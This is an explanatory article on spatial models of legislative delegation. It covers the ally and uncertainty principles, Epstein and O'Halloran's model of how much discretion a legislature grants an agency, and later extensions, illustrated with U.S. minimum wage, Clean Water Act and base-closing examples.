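# Spatial models of legislative delegation and the ally principle

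## The delegation problem and its basic terms

Spatial models of legislative delegation are mathematical models that political scientists use to explain how much freedom a legislature leaves to an expert agency when it writes a law. They are called spatial because they represent every possible policy as a position on a line (or in a space with more dimensions). Every actor has a favourite position, and the distance between two actors' favourites measures how much they disagree. The legislature in these models knows less than the agency, and the two may want different things. The best-known predictions are that a legislature grants more freedom when it is less sure which policy will work, and less freedom when the agency's goals are further from its own. Political scientists call the second prediction, and its corollary that one should pick the like-minded agent, the ally principle.

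American federal law has examples near both extremes. In section 206 of the U.S. Code's *Title 29—Labor*, Congress set the minimum wage at $5.85 an hour from the sixtieth day after May 25, 2007, rising to $6.55 a year later and $7.25 a year after that. No official may adjust the figure to suit the labour market. The rate has stayed at $7.25 since 2009, according to IBTimes UK's *Warning Over $25 Minimum Wage Bill*.

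Congress handled water pollution differently. Section 1311 of Title 33 of the U.S. Code, part of the Clean Water Act, requires industrial polluters to meet limits based on the "best available technology economically achievable". It sets deadlines but no numerical limits on how much of a given pollutant a plant may release. The Administrator of the Environmental Protection Agency sets those limits by regulation. Section 1314 lists the factors the agency must consider, including the age of the equipment, the engineering and the cost, and the list ends with "such other factors as the Administrator deems appropriate".

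A single section can combine the two approaches. Section 206 lets an administrator set minimum piece rates for people who do piecework at home in Puerto Rico or the Virgin Islands, provided the rates are commensurate with the hourly minimum. Congress also takes authority back, as when the 2007 act that raised the minimum wage abolished the special industry committees that had recommended minimum rates for American Samoa.

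### The dispute over abdication

Until the late 1970s, many scholars thought that Congress had given up control over policy when it wrote open-ended laws instead of detailed ones. Epstein and O'Halloran (1999) retell the dispute in *The Nondelegation Doctrine and the Separation of Powers*. The political scientist Theodore Lowi accused legislators of abandoning their duties. He argued that early delegations, such as the one to the Interstate Commerce Commission, had tied the agency to what Congress intended, while later ones were open-ended and allowed organised interests to get the decisions they wanted. Congress rarely cut an agency's budget, revised its mandate or rejected a nominee, which seemed to support this view. Some lawyers, including David Schoenbrod, wanted a stronger nondelegation doctrine, the rule that Congress may not hand its legislative power to the executive. Schoenbrod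 argued that Congress could find the time to write detailed laws if it wanted to, and that delegation let it dodge responsibility for hard choices. In practice, courts require only that a law contain an "intelligible principle" for the agency to follow, which is an easy test to pass.

In the early 1980s Barry Weingast and Mark Moran pointed out that the evidence for abdication fits congressional control just as well. If agencies fear punishment enough, they comply and Congress never has to punish them, so sanctions would be rare whether Congress had perfect control or none. Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz added that legislators need not monitor agencies themselves when aggrieved interest groups will report problems to them. These arguments did not prove that Congress was in control, but they meant that counting budget cuts and rejected nominees could not show whether it was. A useful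 theory would have to predict something else, such as how much discretion different laws leave agencies.

Principal-agent theory, which economists had developed to study relationships such as that between an owner and a manager, offered a way to do this. A *principal* holds authority and may delegate some of it to an *agent*, who acts on the principal's behalf, usually knows more, and has interests of its own. Terry Moe, whom Epstein and O'Halloran quote, described the problem with expert agencies as a mixture of conflict of interest and asymmetric information. The formal study of how a principal should limit an informed agent's choices goes back to Bengt Holmström's 1984 work, as Anesi and Seidmann (2009) note in *Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States*. Epstein and O'Halloran (1999) applied this approach to the American Congress in their book *Delegating Powers*. They compare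 Congress to a firm deciding whether to make a part or buy it. Congress can work out the details of policy in its own committees or leave them to the executive, and each option has drawbacks. On this view, a vague statute is not in itself evidence of abdication, since a self-interested legislature will sometimes want one.

### A line, a shock and two ideal points

The simplest model has one legislature and one agency. Gehlbach's textbook chapter *Delegation* (2013) starts with this kind of set-up, in which a single principal either acts alone or hands authority to an agent. Each actor has an *ideal point*, the outcome it likes best. The legislature's ideal point is 0 and the agency's is a, where a is zero or more. The distance a is called the *preference divergence*, or the agency's *bias*.

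Neither side picks an outcome directly. One of them picks a policy p, and the outcome x is

x = p + ω

where ω is the *policy shock*, a quantity that the legislature does not know when it writes the law. In the pollution example, p might be the strictness of a standard and x the state of the rivers that results. The shock then covers everything in between that a member of Congress cannot foresee, such as how well a treatment process performs at scale. Suppose the shock averages zero, and let its variance σ² measure *policy uncertainty*. *Expertise* means knowing ω before choosing p, so that one can choose a policy that offsets it. The basic model gives the agency perfect expertise and the legislature none.

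Adding the shock to the policy assumes that the shock has the same spread whichever policy anyone chooses, so a modest policy is exactly as risky as an ambitious one. Bendor and Meirowitz (2004), in *Spatial Models of Delegation*, call this assumption canonical but ignored, and show that a surprising number of results in the literature depend on it.

Both actors have a *quadratic loss*, which is x² for the legislature and (x − a)² for the agency. Missing the target by 2 therefore causes four times the loss of missing it by 1. This makes both actors risk-averse, so each would rather miss by 1 for certain (a loss of 1) than take an even chance of hitting the target or missing by 2 (an average loss of 2).

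*Discretion* is the range of policies that the law allows the agency to choose from, and d is the furthest the agency may move from the policy written in the law. In an example from Epstein and O'Halloran, if Congress had capped airborne benzene at one part per million in the Occupational Safety and Health Act, the Secretary of Labor would have had almost no discretion over the limit. A law that lets officials set farm price supports between sixty and ninety percent of parity gives them some discretion.

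Discretion exposes a legislature to *bureaucratic drift*, the gap between the outcome it wanted and the one the agency produces. Epstein and O'Halloran illustrate drift with the House, the Senate and the President, who must all agree to a new law. Suppose they agree on a policy inside the triangle formed by their three ideal points. The agency can then shift policy to the point in the triangle nearest its own ideal, and the shift will last because any further change would make at least one of the three worse off. Lawmakers can try to reduce drift with *ex ante controls*, the limits and procedures they write into the law before the agency acts, or with *ex post controls*, which involve monitoring, reviewing or reversing what the agency has done.

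### All or nothing

Suppose for now that the legislature has only two options. It can set p itself and allow no departure, or it can let the agency choose any p.

If the legislature decides alone, its expected loss is the average of (p + ω)². Expanding the square gives p² + 2pω + ω², and because the shock averages zero, the middle term drops out and leaves p² + σ². The legislature minimizes this loss by setting p = 0, its own ideal point, but it still bears an expected loss of σ² from the shock.

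If the agency decides, it observes ω and sets p = a − ω. The shock cancels, so the outcome is always a. The legislature loses a² with certainty, and the drift is a.

So the legislature delegates when

a² < σ²

or, put another way, when the agency's bias is smaller than the standard deviation of the shock. A biased expert produces the same error every time, while an ignorant legislature produces an error that varies and is zero on average. The legislature picks whichever costs it less.

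For example, suppose the shock is uniform between −R and R, so every value in that range is equally likely. Its variance, σ², is then R²/3. With R = 1, the variance is 1/3 and the cut-off is its square root, about 0.577. The legislature delegates to an agency with a bias of 0.4, because the loss from that bias is 0.16, which is less than 0.333, but it keeps the decision if the agency's bias is 0.7, because the loss is then 0.49. If R doubles to 2, the variance rises fourfold to 4/3 and the cut-off rises to about 1.15, so the legislature delegates to the agency with a bias of 0.7 as well.

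A legislature that is right to delegate will still fairly often do worse than if it had acted alone. With a bias of 0.4 and R = 1, a shock of 0.1 would have caused the legislature almost no loss had it acted alone, but the agency still delivers an outcome of 0.4. Delegation turns out better only when the shock is larger in size than the bias, which happens 60 percent of the time here. At the cut-off, it happens only about 42 percent of the time, but the legislature still breaks even on average because the agency helps when shocks are big, and squaring makes the losses from those shocks especially large. A run of cases in which Congress would have done better by itself is therefore weak evidence that it was wrong to delegate.

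The agency always prefers delegation, because it loses nothing when it sets policy itself and expects to lose a² + σ² under a fixed policy of p = 0. Below the cut-off, delegation therefore leaves both sides better off than a fixed policy does.

The legislature gains nothing by having the agency report ω and then choosing the policy itself if it takes the report at face value, because the agency knows how the report will be used. Suppose the legislature believes any report r and sets p = −r, hoping to bring the outcome to 0. The agency can then report r = ω − a, so the legislature sets p = a − ω and the outcome is a, the same as if it had delegated the decision. How to get truthful information from a subordinate is a separate problem, and one of the main themes that Bendor, Glazer and Hammond survey in *Theories of Delegation in Political Science*.

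The legislature could also write the contingencies into the law, so that each value of the shock triggers its own policy. When the Supreme Court struck down the Line Item Veto Act in *Clinton v. City of New York*, it described some older statutes this way, saying that Congress had decided what should happen in which circumstances and the President only had to determine whether those circumstances had arisen. This works when the relevant circumstances are easy to define and observe. The minimum-wage bill that IBTimes UK describes would tie later increases to two-thirds of the national median hourly wage, a published statistic. A court has no such statistic for identifying the best available wastewater process, so in that case the legislature must still choose between its own guess and the agency's judgement.

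### The two principles

Both of the predictions at the start follow from comparing a² with σ². As a increases, the legislature's loss from delegating grows, while its loss from acting alone stays the same. For a single agency, the *ally principle* therefore says that the case for giving it discretion is stronger the closer its goals are to the legislature's. The principle also applies to choosing between agencies. If two agencies both know the shock, delegating to one with a bias of 0.2 gives a loss of 0.04, and delegating to one with a bias of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.25, so the first is the better choice however large σ² is. This holds only if the two are equally expert, because a close ally who knows nothing about the shock does no better than the legislature's own guess.

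If σ² rises instead, acting alone becomes worse for the principal, while the value of delegating does not change. A principal should therefore give more discretion when it knows less about which policy will work, which is known as the *uncertainty principle*. Anesi and Seidmann use the names "ally principle" and "uncertainty principle", and find conditions under which each can fail.

Epstein and O'Halloran use these claims to predict that Congress will delegate more to a president of its own party, if party is a fair proxy for preferences, and more in complex policy areas. They give airline safety and tax law as contrasting examples. Airline safety takes technical knowledge, and nearly everyone in government wants fewer crashes at a tolerable cost, so σ² is large, a is small, and Congress has good reason to delegate. Tax law is also complicated, but legislators care a great deal about who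 gets which tax breaks and could not count on the executive to make the same choices, so they accept the work of writing the details themselves.

The minimum wage looks more like tax than like a simple question that needs no experts. Its effects are uncertain enough that an opponent of the pending bill can cite an estimate of five million fewer jobs, which IBTimes UK warns against treating as settled. If the comparison explains why Congress sets the wage itself, presumably a is large, meaning that successive administrations would set very different wages. That is a guess, since nobody observes a or σ² directly. With both free to vary, one can rationalise almost any single statute after the fact, which is a weakness in using the model this way. The principles can be tested only against changes in which one quantity moves and the other stays fixed.

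The comparison also leaves out motives unrelated to expertise. Delegation saves legislators time and may let them shift blame. If these benefits have a fixed value b, the legislature delegates when a² < σ² + b. Both principles still hold, but a legislature might now delegate to an agency that knows no more than it does.

When a legislature can only delegate fully or not at all, the principles affect its choice only at the threshold. If σ² is 1/3, an agency keeps complete discretion as its bias grows from 0.1 to 0.5, then loses all of it once the bias passes 0.577. Discretion under actual statutes seldom changes so abruptly. The Clean Water Act leaves much open but gives the agency deadlines and a list of factors to weigh. A legislature that can set such limits must decide how much discretion to grant as well as whether to delegate.

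## Epstein and O'Halloran's model of how much discretion to grant

Closing American military bases is a good example of delegation within limits. After an unpopular round of closings following the Vietnam War, Congress in 1976 required an environmental impact statement before any more, and closings stopped for a dozen years. By 1988 members wanted the savings, but a law naming particular bases would have set district against district, and the Democratic majority did not trust the Defense Department to choose fairly. Under the compromise Epstein and O'Halloran describe, a twelve-member commission would draw up the list. It could include a base only if closing it would pay for itself within six years, and no more than half of the commission's staff could have previously worked for the department. The secretary of defense, and then Congress, could accept or reject the list but not amend it.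 The commission recommended closing 86 bases and realigning 54, and a motion to disapprove failed overwhelmingly in the House.

The formal model in *Delegating Powers* works out how large a limit d a self-interested legislature will set.

### The order of play

The model splits the legislature in two. The *floor* is the median legislator, whose vote decides what passes and whose ideal point is 0. A *committee* of specialists has an ideal point of its own, c. The president and the agency head complete the cast, and they move in this order:

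1. The committee learns something about the shock ω and reports a bill to the floor.
2. The floor passes a law that sets a baseline policy and a limit d on how far the agency may depart from it in either direction.
3. The president appoints the agency head.
4. The agency learns ω exactly.
5. The agency picks any policy within the limit, and the outcome x = p + ω follows.

A floor that wants to make the decision itself sets d = 0. The president cannot veto the law in this version, which later critics objected to.

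The game can be solved by working backward from the last move, since each player anticipates what the next will do. Once the law has fixed the limit, the president does best with an agency head who shares his ideal point, because that person will do in every circumstance what he would have done. So a, the agency's bias, is also the president's distance from the floor. Suppose for now that the committee has learned nothing, so that the floor knows only that ω is uniform between −R and R.

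### What the agency does within the limit

Let the baseline be 0, which turns out to be the right choice. The agency wants the outcome a, so it would like to set p = a − ω, and the law permits any p from −d to d. Its best move depends on where the shock falls:

- If ω is below a − d, the agency would like to raise policy by more than the law allows. It sets p = d, and the outcome ω + d falls short of a.
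- If ω is between a − d and a + d, the limit does not bind. The agency sets p = a − ω and gets a exactly.
- If ω is above a + d, it would like to lower policy by more than the law allows. It sets p = −d, and the outcome ω − d ends up above a.

Suppose R = 1, a = 0.5 and d = 0.5. If the shock is 0.3, the agency sets p = 0.2 and the outcome is 0.5. If the shock is −0.3, the agency would need p = 0.8 to get the same outcome, but the law limits it to p = 0.5, so the outcome is 0.2. In that case the limit makes the floor better off.

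### The best limit

The floor's expected loss is easier to find than the three cases suggest. When the agency is up against its upper limit, outcomes run from −(R − d) up to a. When it is up against its lower limit, they run from a up to R − d. Put together, these constrained outcomes are spread evenly between −(R − d) and R − d, so their average squared distance from 0 is (R − d)²/3. They occur with probability (R − d)/R. The rest of the time, with probability d/R, the outcome is a and the loss is a². For any d up to R − a, then, the expected loss is

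L(d) = [(R − d)³/3 + a²d] / R

and its slope is

L′(d) = [a² − (R − d)²] / R

The slope has a plain interpretation. A little more discretion takes the most extreme outcomes, which lie at a distance R − d from what the floor wants, and replaces them with outcomes at a distance a. That is a good trade while R − d is larger than a, and a bad one afterwards. The floor should therefore stop where the two are equal, which gives

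d = R − a

Beyond this point the loss rises steadily until d = R + a, where the limit never binds and the floor loses a², as it would under complete delegation.

In the example, the best limit is 0.5. Half the time the shock is negative, the agency is at its upper limit, and outcomes are spread evenly between −0.5 and 0.5, for an average loss of 0.083. The other half of the time, the outcome is 0.5 and the loss is 0.25. The floor's overall average loss is 0.167, compared with 0.25 under full discretion and 0.333 if the floor keeps the decision. The agency's expected loss is also 0.167, which is worse for it than full discretion but far better than the 0.583 it would expect under a fixed policy.

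At the best limit, only the upper end of the permitted range constrains the agency, by capping how far it can go in the direction of its bias. The lowest policy the agency ever wants is a − R, which equals −d, so the lower end never constrains it. The floor could lower the baseline and widen d to match, keeping the top of the range where it was, without changing what the agency does. A statute can therefore permit a wider range of policies without giving the agency any freedom it would use.

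If a is R or more, the best limit on discretion is zero. An agency that biased wants a policy above 0 for every possible shock, so with a small d it would choose the cap whatever it learned about the shock. Granting discretion would only raise the policy by d, with no benefit to the legislative floor.

The table gives the results for several agencies when R = 1. The loss from not delegating at all is 0.333 in every row.

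| Agency's bias a | Loss with full discretion | Best limit d | Loss at the best limit | Average outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.010 | 0.9 | 0.009 | 0.09 |
| 0.3 | 0.090 | 0.7 | 0.072 | 0.21 |
| 0.5 | 0.250 | 0.5 | 0.167 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 | 0.490 | 0.3 | 0.261 | 0.21 |
| 0.9 | 0.810 | 0.1 | 0.324 | 0.09 |

Discretion now shrinks gradually as the agency's bias grows, whereas under the all-or-nothing choice it dropped to zero at a bias of 0.577. An agency with a bias of 0.7, which would have received no discretion before, now receives some, and delegating to it is worthwhile. The limit hardly matters for a close ally. Capping the discretion of an agency with a bias of 0.1 reduces the floor's loss by less than 0.001, so a legislature might reasonably leave the limit out if writing it into law takes any effort.

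The last column is the policy bias, the average distance between what the floor wanted and what it gets. The agency reaches a with probability 1 − a/R, and the outcomes at the cap average out to 0, so the bias is

a(1 − a/R)

Average drift rises until a is half of R and then falls. An agency with a bias of 0.3 and one with a bias of 0.7 produce the same average drift, because the floor gives the second much less discretion. A measure of how far policy strays from the wishes of Congress would therefore not distinguish the two agencies, although the floor's expected loss is more than three times as high with the second.

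### A promise the president cannot make

Both branches do worse because the president appoints the agency head after the law passes. Suppose the president's ideal point is 0.5, but he could bind himself before the law passed to appoint someone more moderate. The floor would respond with a higher d. By the same formulas, the president would do best to promise an agency head with an ideal point of about 0.29. His expected loss would fall from 0.167 to 0.112, and the floor's from 0.167 to 0.069. But once the law has passed, he does better by appointing someone who agrees with him, so the floor doesn't believe the promise and sets d for the appointment it expects.

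A legislature can try to get around this by writing the agent's identity into the law, as the base-closing statute partly did through its staffing rule. The worry behind the rule was reasonable. Epstein and O'Halloran note that two years later, Defense Secretary Dick Cheney proposed closings in which more than 99 percent of the lost jobs would have come from Democratic districts.

### Why the limit does not depend on the shock

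The best limit still leaves some outcomes that nobody wants. In the running example, suppose ω is −0.9. The agency goes to its cap of 0.5 and the outcome is −0.4. The floor would like 0 and the agency would like 0.5, so both would welcome a higher policy, and the law forbids it. This happens for every shock between −1 and −0.5, a quarter of the time. (In general the probability is a/2R, so it grows with the agency's bias.)

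The floor could add an exception that lets the agency go past 0.5 when the shock is below −0.5, but only the agency would know whether the shock was that low. With a shock of −0.2, the agency would get an outcome of 0.3 by obeying the cap and 0.5 by claiming the exception, so it would claim the exception. The floor would therefore get relief when both sides want to exceed the cap, but also more drift when only the agency does.

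Economists call an agreement *incomplete* when it cannot specify what should happen in every contingency, often because no court could verify which contingency had arisen. This idea is central to the theory of the firm, from which Epstein and O'Halloran take their account of political transaction costs. A statute with a fixed d is an incomplete contract in this sense. The law can condition on the policy instead, because a judge can read a regulation and see whether it exceeds a cap.

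The assumption is a little stronger than it looks. Since x = p + ω, a legislature that later observed the outcome and the policy could subtract the policy from the outcome to recover the shock, then punish an agency that had claimed the exception falsely. The model rules this out by ending the game when the agency acts. That seems reasonable for a water standard whose effects take ten years to show up and have many other causes, but less so for a decision with quick, measurable results.

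If lotteries are excluded, a law that varies the agency's limits with the shock it reports does no better than one well-chosen list of permitted policies. *The Economics of Convex Function Intervals* (2025) sets out a general version of the delegation problem, in which the principal commits in advance to a rule that assigns an action, or a lottery over actions, to each state the agent might report. Without lotteries, as in most of this literature, the agent makes whatever report gets it the action it likes best among all those the rule offers, so the rule amounts to a list of permitted policies.

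The list need not be an unbroken range, and a legislature might conceivably gain by forbidding some middling policies and allowing more extreme ones. Ricardo Alonso and Niko Matouschek worked out in 2008 when this does not pay. Their test, as *Optimal Defaults, Limited Enforcement and the Regulation of Contracts* (2022) presents it, uses a quantity called the *backward bias*. For each state θ, one takes the agent's preferred action, subtracts the average of the actions that the principal would prefer across all states up to θ, and multiplies by the probability of a state that low. If the result is a strictly convex function of θ, the best permitted set contains no decision, one decision or an interval. In Epstein and O'Halloran's model, let θ = −ω, so that the floor wants the policy θ and the agency wants θ + a. The backward bias is then

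T(θ) = (θ + R)(θ + R + 2a) / 4R

Its second derivative, 1/(2R), is positive, so the condition holds. A baseline with a limit on each side is therefore as good as any other list the floor could write.

A legislature can also use instruments other than a list of permitted policies. Gailmard (2009), in *Discretion Rather than Rules*, compares such lists with a "menu law", an incentive scheme that varies with the state and gets the bureau to reveal what it knows. He too finds that the best simple restriction is a connected interval, but he shows that such restrictions are not optimal unless something limits the legislature's other instruments. Suppose, for example, that Congress could charge the agency 2a for each unit by which it raised policy. The agency would then minimise (p + ω − a)² + 2ap by choosing p = −ω, and Congress would get its ideal outcome every time without learning the shock.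 This requires an agency that weighs lost money against bad outcomes in exactly the right proportion, which few agencies do, and a Congress that is free to take the money away. Setting d = R − a is optimal only if Congress cannot use such a charge.

The result that discretion falls to zero at a = R also depends on Congress treating each decision separately, and most agencies make many. *Optimal Delegation in a Multidimensional World* (2022) considers an agent who makes two decisions and has the same bias on both. When the bias is at least half the range of the state (a ≥ R here), delegating the decisions one at a time would eliminate all discretion. The paper shows that the principal should instead fix a budget for the two together and let the agent divide it. For example, a law could cap the combined strictness of the pollution standards for two industries. The agency would like both to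 be stricter but has no reason to favour either industry, so it uses what it knows to decide which standard to tighten at the expense of the other. If the two shocks are independent and uniform, the loss on each decision is half what it would be without delegation (0.167 instead of 0.333 when R = 1), however large the agency's bias is.

### What the committee's report changes

Congress can get expertise from its own committees instead of relying on the executive. The committee that drafts a bill has held hearings and employs staff, and the floor can try to infer what the committee knows from what it proposes. The committee realises this, so it may shade its proposal to influence what the floor infers. Whether the floor can learn anything from the bill depends on how far apart their policy preferences are.

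In a simplified version of the model, the committee learns only whether the shock is positive or negative, and reports which. If the floor believes a report of "positive", the range of possible shocks shrinks from 2R to R. The floor moves its baseline to −R/2 to offset the expected shock, and the best limit on discretion falls from R − a to R/2 − a. With R = 1 and a = 0.5, that limit is zero, so the floor does best by writing the policy itself. Its expected loss is 0.083, half of what it could achieve through the agency without the report.

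This works only if the committee is willing to report truthfully. A committee with an ideal point of c that, like the agency, wants a higher outcome than the floor does is tempted to always report a negative shock, because the floor would respond by raising the policy. When the shock is positive, an honest report leads to an average outcome of 0 and a false one to an average outcome of 1, so the committee prefers honesty only if c is closer to 0 than to 1. A committee at 0.4 is therefore credible. The floor ignores the report of a committee at 0.6, even if that committee knows just as much, and gives the agency a limit of 0.5, as it would with no report.

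The value of the committee's work depends in turn on the agency. With an agency at 0.5, an honest report saves the floor 0.083. With an agency at 0.1, it saves less than 0.001, because the floor already had an expert it could nearly trust. Epstein and O'Halloran study how an agency affects a committee's incentive to gather information. The comparison suggests that a committee has little reason to study the issue if it expects the floor to delegate to a friendly executive.

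Floors sometimes overrule their committees. In 1990 the House Armed Services Committee proposed closing the naval base on Staten Island, which experts had long thought unnecessary. Susan Molinari, a first-term Republican who represented the area, claimed that the committee had singled her out, warned other members that their bases could be next, and won a vote that gutted the proposal. The committee knew that many liberal Democrats from the surrounding districts opposed the base, so members had some reason to suspect its motives. But they also had their own bases to protect, which explains the vote at least as well as doubt about the committee's information does.

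### The three propositions

From the full game Epstein and O'Halloran derive three propositions, which they went on to test on postwar American laws:

- The floor gives the executive less discretion the closer the committee's ideal point is to the floor's.
- It gives more discretion the closer the president's ideal point is to the floor's.
- It gives more discretion the more uncertain it is about the effects of policy.

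The last two are the ally principle and the uncertainty principle, and they can be read straight off d = R − a.

The proposition about committees applies the ally principle to a choice between two experts. The floor can get its information from the committee or from the agency, and it leans towards whichever it trusts more, so a committee closer to the floor's views leads to less delegation to the agency. Unlike a simpler account of Congress and the bureaucracy, the model implies that an agency's power depends partly on who sits on a House committee, even if nothing about the agency, the president or the policy has changed.

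The formula behind the proposition about uncertainty assumes that the floor knows R exactly. A legislature that had no idea how likely different shocks were could not do this calculation. Two recent papers on delegation in general, *Delegation without Priors* (2026) and *Random Cap* (2026), study a principal in roughly that position, who knows the agent's bias and wants the best guarantee whatever the true distribution. In both papers the best rule is random, with the principal drawing the agent's limits by lot. It is hard to imagine Congress doing this. *Random Cap* also warns that a single upper bound may be too restrictive if the agent's bias changes with the state. The one-sided cap in Epstein and O'Halloran's model likewise relies on an agency that always leans the same way by the same amount.

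## Which assumptions the two predictions depend on

The formula d = R − a comes from a model with squared losses, policies on a single line, and one shock that affects every policy equally. These assumptions simplify the algebra, but nobody has checked that a real legislature satisfies them. Bendor and Meirowitz vary the shape of the loss function and the number of dimensions to see which familiar results still hold. Surprisingly few of the results depend on risk aversion, but many depend on the shock being the same for every policy.

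### Risk aversion

A calculation shows that even a risk-neutral legislature delegates. Delegation therefore can't be explained only as insurance, in which a risk-averse legislature accepts a sure loss of a² to avoid an uncertain one.

Let the loss be the distance from the ideal point raised to a power k, so that k = 2 is the quadratic case. When k = 1 the loss is simply the distance, and a legislature is indifferent between missing by 1 for certain and an even chance of missing by 0 or 2. When k = 1/2 it prefers the gamble, which has an average loss of 0.71, to the certain loss of 1. With a shock spread uniformly between −R and R, the best policy for a legislature acting alone is still 0, and its expected loss is Rᵏ/(k + 1). Full delegation costs it aᵏ. It therefore delegates when

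a < R / (k + 1)^(1/k)

| Loss function | Sure miss of 1, or even chance of 0 and 2? | Expected loss acting alone | Cut-off for full delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic (k = 2) | Sure miss | R²/3 | 0.577R |
| Linear (k = 1) | Indifferent | R/2 | 0.5R |
| Square root (k = 1/2) | Gamble | 2√R/3 | 0.444R |

A legislature that likes gambles is more selective about its agents, but it still delegates to the close ones. However small k gets, the cut-off never falls below about 0.368R. The gamble scatters outcomes around the legislature's favourite point and almost always misses it, so anyone with a favourite point does better with an expert who reliably produces an outcome close to it.

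The best limit on discretion doesn't depend on k either. It comes from comparing two distances, R − d and a, and any legislature that prefers nearer outcomes makes that comparison the same way. If the shock is uniform and the law can set only one permitted range, the best limit is d = R − a for all three legislatures in the table.

Risk aversion does matter to one version of the uncertainty principle. In the table, raising R makes every possible miss proportionally larger, which is bad for everyone. But variance can also rise because a few shocks become huge while most become harmless. Suppose the shock is −1 or 1 with equal chances, and then changes so that it is 0 three-quarters of the time and −4 or 4 an eighth of the time each. The variance rises from 1 to 4. With a quadratic loss, the legislature becomes more willing to delegate, and its cut-off rises from 1 to 2. With a square-root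 loss, its expected loss from acting alone falls from 0.71 to 0.5, so its cut-off drops from 0.5 to 0.25 and it delegates less even though variance has risen. (Before the change, this legislature does best by setting p at 1 or −1, which gives it an even chance of an outcome of 0.) Such a legislature is unusual, because it treats a disastrous outcome as only slightly worse than a bad one.

### The same shock for every policy

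The assumption that every policy carries the same shock leaves the legislature with no safe option. It also lets an expert always cancel the shock by moving policy the same distance in the opposite direction. Because the shock is the only unknown, anyone who learns the outcome of one policy can work out the outcomes of all the others.

That assumption may be reasonable for a policy with one familiar instrument whose effect everyone slightly misjudges, but it is less reasonable for water pollution. A regulator who knows what happens when plants remove 90 percent of a pollutant has a fair idea of what removing 91 percent would involve, but a much poorer idea of what removing 99.9 percent would involve.

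Steven Callander's model, published in 2008, drops the assumption. In it, the line linking policies to outcomes is a Brownian motion, a random path that has a general direction but moves unpredictably. An expert knows the whole path. A non-expert who knows the outcome of one policy can predict the outcomes of similar policies fairly well, but the predictions get worse as the policies get further from the known one.

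Suppose the status quo produces an outcome of 1 and the legislature wants 0. Each unit by which it changes policy lowers the outcome by one unit on average, and adds v to the variance. If the legislature moves policy by t, its expected quadratic loss is

(1 − t)² + vt

The legislature's best policy change is t = 1 − v/2, which is smaller than the change it would make if it were certain of the effects. With v = 0.5, it moves policy by 0.75 and its expected loss is 0.4375. It would rather delegate to an expert than set policy itself if the expert's bias is below about 0.66.

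As v rises, the legislature moves less, and once v reaches 2 it leaves the status quo alone and loses 1. More uncertainty can't increase that loss, because the legislature has stopped taking the risk. It will therefore never hand the decision to an agency with a bias above 1, however complicated the subject. With a fixed shock, by contrast, enough uncertainty would justify full delegation to any agency, however biased. So the uncertainty principle now holds only up to a point, which depends on how much the legislature dislikes the status quo. The ally principle still holds, since a closer expert still produces a better outcome.

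The two models also differ in what happens after the agency acts. Suppose the agency has a bias of 0.4 and produces an outcome of 0.4. If the shock is fixed and lasts, the legislature can then lower policy by 0.4 and get exactly the outcome it wanted, so it no longer needs the agency's expertise. An agency that foresaw this would be reluctant to reveal what it knew unless the legislature could commit to leaving the policy alone.

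On Callander's path the legislature learns much less. If the agency picked the nearest policy that gave an outcome of 0.4, and v is again 0.5, the legislature's best revision moves policy by only 0.15 and lowers its expected loss from 0.16 to 0.1375. If v is 0.8 or more, the legislature does best to leave the agency's policy unchanged. An agency working on a hard enough problem is therefore fairly safe from being overruled, even if the legislature hasn't promised to accept its policy.

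Bendor and Meirowitz relate four institutional features to observable patterns of delegation: commitment, monitoring, the cost of specializing and the presence of several principals. They argue that relaxing the standard assumptions leads back towards the older, informal literature on public administration, whose reasons for delegating they find more plausible than some that political scientists have since formalized and tested. The risk-aversion calculation also suggests a simpler reason for delegating than insurance, which is that the agency can reliably produce something close to what the legislature wants.

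### More dimensions and more principals

Most laws involve more than one goal. If policy has two dimensions, each with an independent shock of variance σ², a legislature acting alone loses 2σ² on average, while an expert agency offsets both shocks. Full delegation is then worthwhile when the squared distance to the agency is less than 2σ², so a legislature will accept a more distant agency when more dimensions are uncertain.

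The ally principle holds here only if "closest" means closest by the legislature's own priorities. Suppose the legislature cares four times as much about clean rivers as about compliance costs. One agency differs from it by 0.3 on rivers and agrees on costs, and another agrees on rivers and differs by 0.5 on costs. The second agency is the better ally, even though the first is closer in unweighted distance. The second causes a loss of 0.5² = 0.25, against 4 × 0.3² = 0.36 for the first. An index that places everyone on a single left–right scale could rank the two agencies wrongly.

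A second dimension can also make a very biased agency easier to control. Anesi and Seidmann describe a 2009 model by Frédéric Koessler and David Martimort in which the agent is biased by different amounts on two decisions. The principal can get information from the agent by pushing each decision away from what the agent prefers. The agent still responds to what it knows, however large its bias, but it never gets its ideal decision on either dimension.

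With several principals, it is unclear whose ally the agency should be, because each can follow the ally principle perfectly and still disagree with the others about whom to appoint. For example, a House at −0.3 and a Senate at 0.3 might compromise on a policy of 0 if they wrote the details themselves. With a shock variance of 1/3 and quadratic losses, each would then expect to lose 0.09 + 0.333 = 0.423. The Senate would most prefer an agency at 0.3. But delegation needs the consent of both chambers, and the House will accept an agency on the Senate's side of 0 only if the agency's bias is below about 0.35, whereas a single legislature at 0 would accept a bias of up to 0.577.

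### When only a few situations are possible

Models of delegation usually let the shock take any value in a range. Anesi and Seidmann change only this assumption, limiting the shock to a few equally likely and evenly spaced values. This alters the best law considerably.

Their example is a jury. Many people believe that juries are too inclined to reach a verdict, and may convict on a lesser charge when the evidence on a serious one is unclear. Suppose the evidence shows that the defendant either committed murder or did nothing. The judge can then forbid a manslaughter conviction, so that a jury that would have settled for manslaughter has to choose between murder and acquittal, and acquits if it isn't sure of murder.

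Legislatures can do the same thing to agencies. Suppose the right policy for the legislature is 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, and only the agency knows which. (The range has a length of 1, so R is 1/2.) An agency with a bias of 0.1 would like to set 0.433 when the legislature wants 0.333. If the law permits only those four policies, the agency's nearest choice is 0.333, and the agency chooses the policy the legislature wants in every situation. This works for any bias up to 1/6. The continuous model has no gaps between the policies the legislature might want, so the best law there was a single upper cap. Anesi and Seidmann cite Gailmard's observation that the Federal Trade Commission, like other agencies, typically faces an up-or-down choice.

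When the bias is larger, the legislature has to compromise, but it still leaves gaps between the permitted policies. For biases a between 1/3 and 1/2, the best list is

{a/2, 3a/2, a/2 + 2/3}

When the agency's bias is 0.4, the law lets it choose 0.2, 0.6 or 0.867. If the legislature wants 0, the agency wants 0.4, which is equally far from 0.2 and 0.6. By assumption, the agency breaks such ties in the legislature's favour, so it chooses 0.2. If the law also permitted 0.4, the agency would choose that instead.

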